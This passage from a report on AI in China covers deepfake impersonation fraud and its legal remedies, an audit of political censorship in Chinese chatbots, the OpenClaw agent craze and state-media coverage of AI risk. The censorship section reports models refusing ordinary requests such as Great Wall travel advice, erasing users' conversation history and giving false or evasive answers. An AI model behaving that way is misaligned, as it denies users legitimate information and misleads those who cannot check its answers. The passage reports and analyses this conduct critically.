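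Even a perfect AI label would show only that someone used AI, not whether the person in the video agreed. A viewer could have read the notice on Wu's video and assumed she had licensed a digital double. CCTV wrote that such labels had become a "shield" for infringers. It also described a series of labelled videos about poor, suffering boys, all called Xiaohai, that still moved many viewers to buy goods to help them. On 30 September 2026, the authorities launched a campaign against fake personas in short videos and told platforms not to relax their checks just because a video has an AI label.

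Labels are even less useful against a fraud like the one in Fuzhou. Rules that took effect in January 2023 required separate consent for editing someone's face or voice, and a prominent label where the result might confuse the public, but they did not stop the fraudster who called Guo three months later.

### What the enforcement figures count

On 6 November 2026, less than three weeks after Wu's post, the CAC announced the results of another campaign. China National Radio reported that platforms had removed over 47,000 items and dealt with 3,961 accounts. That was more than five times as many items as in November 2025, but almost two-thirds fewer accounts. These figures do not show whether impersonation had grown or shrunk, because the CAC did not say how long the campaign had lasted and removal counts depend as much on how hard platforms look for fakes as on how many exist.

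The 2026 campaign also covered much more than fraud, so its totals can't be used as a count of scams. Some of the accounts the CAC listed had used stolen faces to sell goods, but others had spread a rumour that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease or put celebrities into vulgar dance videos.

There seems to be no official count of deepfake frauds in China, and no good survey of how many people fear them. Security companies' estimates would be a weak substitute, because those companies sell protection against the same frauds. Judges in Beijing's Haidian district reviewed AI infringement cases in the national database of judgments from January 2024 to June 2026, and CCTV reports that nearly 80% concerned the right to one's likeness. The victims were mostly models, actors and influencers. That may partly reflect who can afford to sue, and Fan points out that ordinary people often never learn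 that someone has used their face.

### Who should carry the burden

Article 1019 of China's Civil Code forbids making, using or publishing someone's likeness without consent, and specifically bans forging it with information technology. Fan notes that the victim does not have to show that the infringer profited.

The Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. China has no dedicated AI law, according to Global Times' *China's top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026), so the guidelines mainly explain how existing laws apply. An AI copy counts as a person's likeness if the public can recognise the person, even if the copy isn't exact. Cloning a recognisable voice without consent is also an infringement. Victims facing harm that would be hard to repair can ask for an injunction, and China Youth Daily reports that a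 judge may direct it at the platform or the AI company as well as the user.

In practice, though, victims still do most of the work of enforcing their rights. Fan estimates that a convincing fake costs a few dozen yuan and takes minutes to make, while a lawsuit often lasts more than half a year. A victim must find the fake, preserve evidence and complain, and may then see the seller move to another platform. Li Ya, a Beijing lawyer, told Jiang it was unrealistic to expect victims to do this alone. The court's guidelines help somewhat by letting judges collect evidence that a victim can't obtain.

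Consumers also struggle to protect themselves. "We cannot expect every consumer to become an expert at spotting deception," said Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, in Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). If a fake celebrity pitch amounts to fraud, buyers can claim a refund plus three times the price. But the fake Wu sold a product for around 80 yuan on average, and few people will go to court over that amount. Fan therefore wants consumer groups and prosecutors to sue on behalf of buyers.

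Fan would put most of the burden on platforms. They take a cut of each livestream sale, hold sellers' identity records and can see when a new account with a famous face suddenly starts selling a lot. Fan mainly proposes that platforms check that the person on screen, the account and whoever receives the money belong together, and withhold payment if they do not. This is a good idea because a banned seller can open another account in minutes but will find it harder to replace the business that collects the money.

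Platforms reply that detection is difficult. Li Liang of Douyin called it an industry-wide challenge and compared it to a game of cat and mouse. Identity checks can also fail. CCTV describes a Hangzhou case in which two offenders used AI-made video to get past a shopping platform's face check. But the difficulty of detection is a weaker objection to withholding payment, which does not depend only on recognising a fake. For now, platforms can largely rely on a notice-and-removal rule, under which they must act once a victim complains. The Supreme People's Court applies the same principle to companies whose AI generates infringing content. In some cases, courts have gone further. *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026) reports that an actress sued two companies over a short drama that used her face. One of the companies operated a video platform that carried the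 drama. The court ordered both to apologise and pay compensation.

When CCTV asked several popular Chinese AI tools in November 2026 to make celebrity sales videos, all of them refused. But online shops that turned down such orders in a platform's chat accepted them privately for around 200 yuan, even after the reporter admitted to having no permission. Some shops said the customer would be responsible for any infringement. Song Shuo, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV that the shops were wrong and that a victim could demand the full compensation from the shop that made the fake. Stricter rules for mainstream tools would do little about shops that use other software.

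Sellers are probably easier to pursue than anonymous video-makers, since someone has to supply the goods. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court chose a case against a seller as a model case. A company selling parenting books had hired a livestream promoter, who combined clips of a well-known speaker with an AI imitation of the speaker's voice. The Beijing Internet Court held the company jointly liable because it had not checked whether the speaker had agreed. The company had to apologise and pay 120,000 yuan, about half of what the speaker had asked for. Livestream-selling rules in force since February 2026 also make it harder to avoid responsibility by using a borrowed account, because anyone who actually runs another person's livestream takes on the operator's duties.

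In April 2026, a body representing actors called for consent and a share of the profits when producers use AI versions of performers, the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. Its members evidently expect a legitimate market in digital doubles.

The size of damages awards may matter as much as who pays them. An award of 120,000 yuan would be about 9% of the estimated product sales in Wu's case, low enough for a dishonest seller to treat as a business expense. Fan argues that courts should base damages on the sales made by using a stolen face, and add punitive damages in serious cases.

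## Chatbot censorship and what state media say about AI safety

The CAC, the regulator that makes platforms take down deepfakes, also polices what chatbots say about politics. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the rules and tests how Chinese models behave under them.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

In the summer of 2023 the government issued interim measures on generative AI. Under Article 4, AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, a company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC. By the CAC's count, 238 services completed this filing in 2024. Sheehan writes that the CAC greatly weakened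 the regulation as China's leaders shifted their priority from control to catching up with ChatGPT, but the political restrictions remained.

CAC teams also inspect the models. Pan and Xu cite the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which says the inspectors look for a high rate of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. That gives companies a reason to teach their models the official answer instead of only making them refuse.

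A company can shape a chatbot's answers at three stages. It first chooses the text the model learns from. During a CAC campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the AI company Baichuan had dropped questionable sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages. Even without such standards, a model that learns from the Chinese web will miss a lot of material on subjects such as protests, because censors have spent decades deleting it.

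In the second stage, the company trains the model further, rewarding acceptable answers until the model tends to produce them. In the third, separate software checks the user's question or the model's answer and blocks anything it recognises as forbidden. In the same 2025 campaign, the CAC said that companies including 360 had made such software better at catching politically sensitive and pornographic content.

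DeepSeek's R1, the model that made the company famous worldwide in January 2025, shows the effects of censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 by asking it in Chinese to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics, 49 of them about censorship and the media. Some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which probably came from a separate filter rather than from the model itself.

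DeepSeek also refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall. They suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong. On some questions, Baidu's Ernie Bot suggests changing the subject and then erases the earlier conversation from the user's history.

### An audit of nine models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked most models every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, collecting 14,500 answers from each of these models in each language.

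| Model | Origin | Refused, when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| The five American models | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

The accuracy results are less clear-cut. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu scored. Baichuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, within the American range. But Baichuan's figure makes it look more accurate than it is, because it refused most questions and so had fewer chances to get one wrong.

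Some wrong answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. One Chinese model's answer to a question about internet censorship was that the government manages the internet according to law, with no mention of the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another model's answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. This error may not be deliberate, because models often generate false information about people who rarely appear in their training data, and censorship of the Chinese web would make Liu one of them.

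Training data clearly contributes to the gap between Chinese and American models, but it does not appear to be the main cause. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of censorship bias in every model it tested, and Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature on how Chinese propaganda gets into the data that developers use worldwide, though without proof that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. If data were the main cause, switching from Chinese to English should have removed most of the difference. In Pan and Xu's test, all the models refused more often in Chinese, but the language mattered much less than the model's country of origin. The Chinese and American models were much closer on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering.

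ChatGLM's low refusal rate fits the same explanation, because Pan and Xu used a version released before the 2023 measures took effect. But one model is weak evidence, and they suggest that its academic origins could also explain the difference. They do not claim to have proved that regulation causes the refusals. Their test is also getting old, since their supplement dates the questions to June 2023 and DeepSeek is the only Chinese model in the study from 2025.

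### What users make of it

There is too little evidence to say whether Chinese users most often mock chatbots' refusals, resent them, approve of them or hardly notice them. Censors remove criticism of censorship, so a shortage of complaints on Chinese social media would not prove that few users object. The polls do not help much either. People reported inaccurate answers in the Melbourne and KPMG survey, but these could be wrong recipes or false accounts of a protest.

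Indifference to censorship is at least plausible, since someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may never see a refusal. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, written when Chinese models were weaker than they are now, judged the best of them close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship.

Pan and Xu are more worried about people who do not realise that anything is missing. Users who know about politics often ask sensitive questions just to test the system and learn little from the result, while less informed users want the facts. If less informed users get an apology or a wrong answer instead, the censorship is harder to spot than a deleted post. Someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo has no reason to doubt a chatbot's answer that he was a Japanese scientist. China has also blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, so most people can't easily compare answers.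 The 68% of Chinese respondents who were willing to trust AI therefore cannot be counted as approving of censorship.

### The OpenClaw craze

State media faced a different problem in early 2026, when the public became more excited about OpenClaw than regulators thought was safe. OpenClaw is an AI product that can read and write files, control a browser and carry out tasks on its own. People called it "the lobster", after its icon, and called setting it up "raising lobsters".

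Almost a thousand people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for free help installing the AI agent nicknamed "lobster", according to Bork's *Local AI Agents in China*. City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China, Sparks US$36,000 Installation Boom* (2026) reports that some people claimed to have earned as much as 260,000 yuan by installing it for others. In Xiamen, the AI entrepreneur Huang Yanyan planned an evening talk for 30 people, and 200 came, including parents with children and students from out of town. Huang, who used to work in property, told a Fujian newspaper in *突然爆火的AI“龙虾”* (2026) that people once queued outside sales offices for flats and now queued for lobsters.

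The government's response to OpenClaw was mixed. According to Liao and Chen's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (2026), the national computer emergency response team warned on 10 March that the software's default security settings were weak and that an attacker who got in could easily take over the whole system. Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) places this team under the CAC. Meanwhile, Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that Shenzhen, Wuxi and other cities encouraged the craze by announcing subsidies of 2 million to 10 million yuan to attract start-ups.

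Newspapers mostly repeated the warnings and added practical objections. A local paper told readers not to follow the trend blindly in *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026), an article about people who had paid 500 yuan to install OpenClaw and then 199 yuan to remove it. In the state-run Science and Technology Daily, *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (Qi, 2026) described users who had lost important data or had private information leaked, criminals who hid malware in add-ons, and running costs of several hundred yuan a day. Hu Xia, a scientist at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compared OpenClaw to a knife without a sheath.

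Sheehan also describes an article in the same newspaper about the anxiety behind the craze. Its author argued that both AI and "technological anxiety" must be controllable, and called OpenClaw an "emotional amplifier" for people's fear of being left behind. The author asked technology companies not to exaggerate what their products can do and told platforms to stop promoting the idea that people who don't use AI will fall behind.

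This was sensible advice, but state media had helped spread the fear. In 2019 a top state newspaper, quoted in Asterisk, told readers, "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye." Sheehan quotes the technology writer Poe Zhao, who blames Chinese media and video platforms for endlessly repeating that learning the latest AI tool leads to a well-paid job.

### Reassurance about work

State media have tried to reassure people about jobs. In March 2026, People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a commentary arguing that AI is not stealing people's rice bowls, or livelihoods. Its author pointed to lifelong learning and other education plans as a "safety net for workers". Sheehan notes that none of these plans would give money to people who lose their jobs.

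Other commentaries compare today's worries to earlier fears that proved mistaken. Qiu Chaoyi's *人工智能越来越强，咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗？* (2026), published in January on Huanqiu, the Chinese website of Global Times, says that people also feared mass unemployment when steam engines replaced horse-drawn carriages. Qiu accepts that AI may take over some entry-level and standardised jobs but calls anxiety useless and tells workers to improve their skills. Qiu cites more than 70 newly recognised occupations in five years and 12.67 million new urban jobs in 2025 as evidence of new opportunities. Neither figure shows how many people lost work over the same period or whether they could do the new jobs.

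*把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026), a spring commentary, similarly urges readers to look for opportunities behind the worrying news. It reports 3.5 openings for every qualified AI specialist. That is encouraging for engineers, but employers are recruiting fewer sales and clerical staff.

Huanqiu also published a rebuttal of a foreign report that imagines a global crisis caused by AI in 2028. According to the rebuttal, the report magnifies present anxiety and ignores how markets, people and governments adapt. The rebuttal reassures readers that the Chinese state can cushion the shock, citing the employment risk assessments in the AI+ plan.

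Official policy documents are sometimes more direct than newspapers. Sheehan quotes a national AI safety framework from September 2025, which warns that the value of labour is diminishing and that demand for traditional labour will fall significantly. Officials evidently took the danger seriously at a time when commentators were telling the public not to take it seriously.

### Which dangers get attention

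State media cover many of AI's dangers. They have reported extensively on deepfake fraud, and their coverage of OpenClaw focused on data leaks, hackers and hype. In July 2026 the overseas edition of People's Daily carried Wang Meihua's *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* (2026), with a column on students who let AI think for them. Wang compares this to eating bread that someone else has already chewed. Many readers probably share this concern, which was more common than fear of job losses in the survey Wei cites.

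The state's own use of AI gets less attention, at least in these articles. Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), a commentary in the Party journal Qiushi, is a good example because it is otherwise quite critical. Wen warns that AI could come to decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor question it. Wen also quotes Xi Jinping, who said in July 2026 that AI's "double-edged sword" effect was becoming more evident. But Wen's proposals for accountability address companies, platforms and developers. Wen does not mention political filters in chatbots or government surveillance, the AI danger that students at Tsinghua and Peking University named most often.

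A handful of articles can't show how much space state media give each danger overall. That would require a count over many months, with separate totals for outlets aimed at Chinese readers and those aimed at foreigners.

### Warnings about superintelligence

Chinese state media carry warnings, some of them strong, that AI could escape human control. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and then explained why in an interview with the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (Shen, 2023). Zeng said that six months would not be enough to prepare for the risks, and that the challenge from AI might be more urgent than climate change.

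People's Daily interviewed Zeng again in early 2026, this time about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Zeng doubts that the current method of training AI on human feedback will work on such a system, and wants an international body with real power to coordinate safety (People's Daily, 2026). Zeng says it would be better to slow down a little than to lead humanity into a danger it could never recover from. In February, China Daily ran an English version under the words "Better slow than sorry" (*Superintelligence development*, 2026).

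The financial outlet Yicai has also covered Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Jin (2025) reports his warning that artificial general intelligence is arriving faster than expected and that nobody has a theoretical guarantee of its safety. In April 2026, Yao and scientists from several countries signed a statement in London about AI-driven attacks. According to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026), they warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skills could have some of a state's cyberattack abilities.

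So AI safety is not a taboo subject for state media, but these articles are mostly interviews with experts, and editors sometimes distance their outlets from the experts' views. China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), which prints the engineer Wu Hequan's views on the risks of AI agents, carries a notice that they are not necessarily the newspaper's own.

State media were much less receptive when Americans called for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that leading AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He also asked the United States to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Global Times, a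 nationalist state tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A Foreign Ministry spokesperson criticised "fear-mongering", which Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes as a reply to Amodei's warning about Chinese AI.

Four days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the proposal to an "ulterior motive" of keeping control of the market. Its reporters pointed out that Anthropic was buying huge amounts of computing power and preparing to go public. They also quoted David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were seeking rules in their own favour.

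Some of this criticism is fair, because Beijing has reason to distrust a proposal to slow everyone down when it comes with measures to keep China behind. But a company can be right about a danger even if it has a commercial motive for describing it, and the article discusses Anthropic's motives far more than whether the danger is real. It does concede that "legitimate safety concerns" need global discussion. Zeng had called for a slower pace in People's Daily only seven months earlier, so the objection was evidently to who was proposing a slowdown and the terms they attached.

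### Manufactured optimism or earned trust

In its video of 6 September 2026, Xinhua gave three possible reasons why Chinese people like AI: practical benefits in daily life, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. Qian also points to rapid change but thinks it taught people to fear being left behind, which Xinhua does not mention.

On 16 November Xinhua published *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). It reports that 65% of Australians see more risk than benefit, up from 52% in 2024, and that 76% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, but it gives no reasons for these views. Together, the two articles present Chinese optimism as well founded, but they don't explain why Australians might be worried or mention that about half of Chinese workers expect to lose their own jobs to AI. The contrast is weak evidence, because the Australian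 article is a routine item of a few sentences. Both articles are also in English, so they are better evidence of the image Xinhua presents abroad than of what people in China read.

Constant good news about AI in state media probably has some effect on public opinion, and one view is that it produces the optimism seen in polls. But people in China do not simply adopt the mood that state media promote. Many kept installing OpenClaw after official warnings. In January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a 1999 pop song that mentions Windows 98, as "New Bot", a cheerful song about AI and robots. The remake flopped, and listeners returned to the original and left comments mourning the optimism of that time.

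The 2026 Ipsos survey is a better check because Ipsos questioned people around the time of the People's Daily commentary on rice bowls. The share of workers who expected to lose their job still rose by 9 points, though it may have risen further without the reassurance.

The other view is that people trust AI because they can see the government regulating it. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 69% of Chinese respondents considered current safeguards sufficient. China does have such rules, including mandatory labels on AI-made content. Sheehan writes that online debate about face-swapping apps first drew the Party's attention to deepfakes. But people learn about the safeguards largely from state-controlled media, so their confidence may partly reflect how those media describe the rules.

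The reasons for trust also differ by danger. The OpenClaw warnings were specific, and users who lost files could confirm that the danger was real. Users can't check chatbot safety assessments in the same way, because the regulator that approves the models also limits what they can say about the government.
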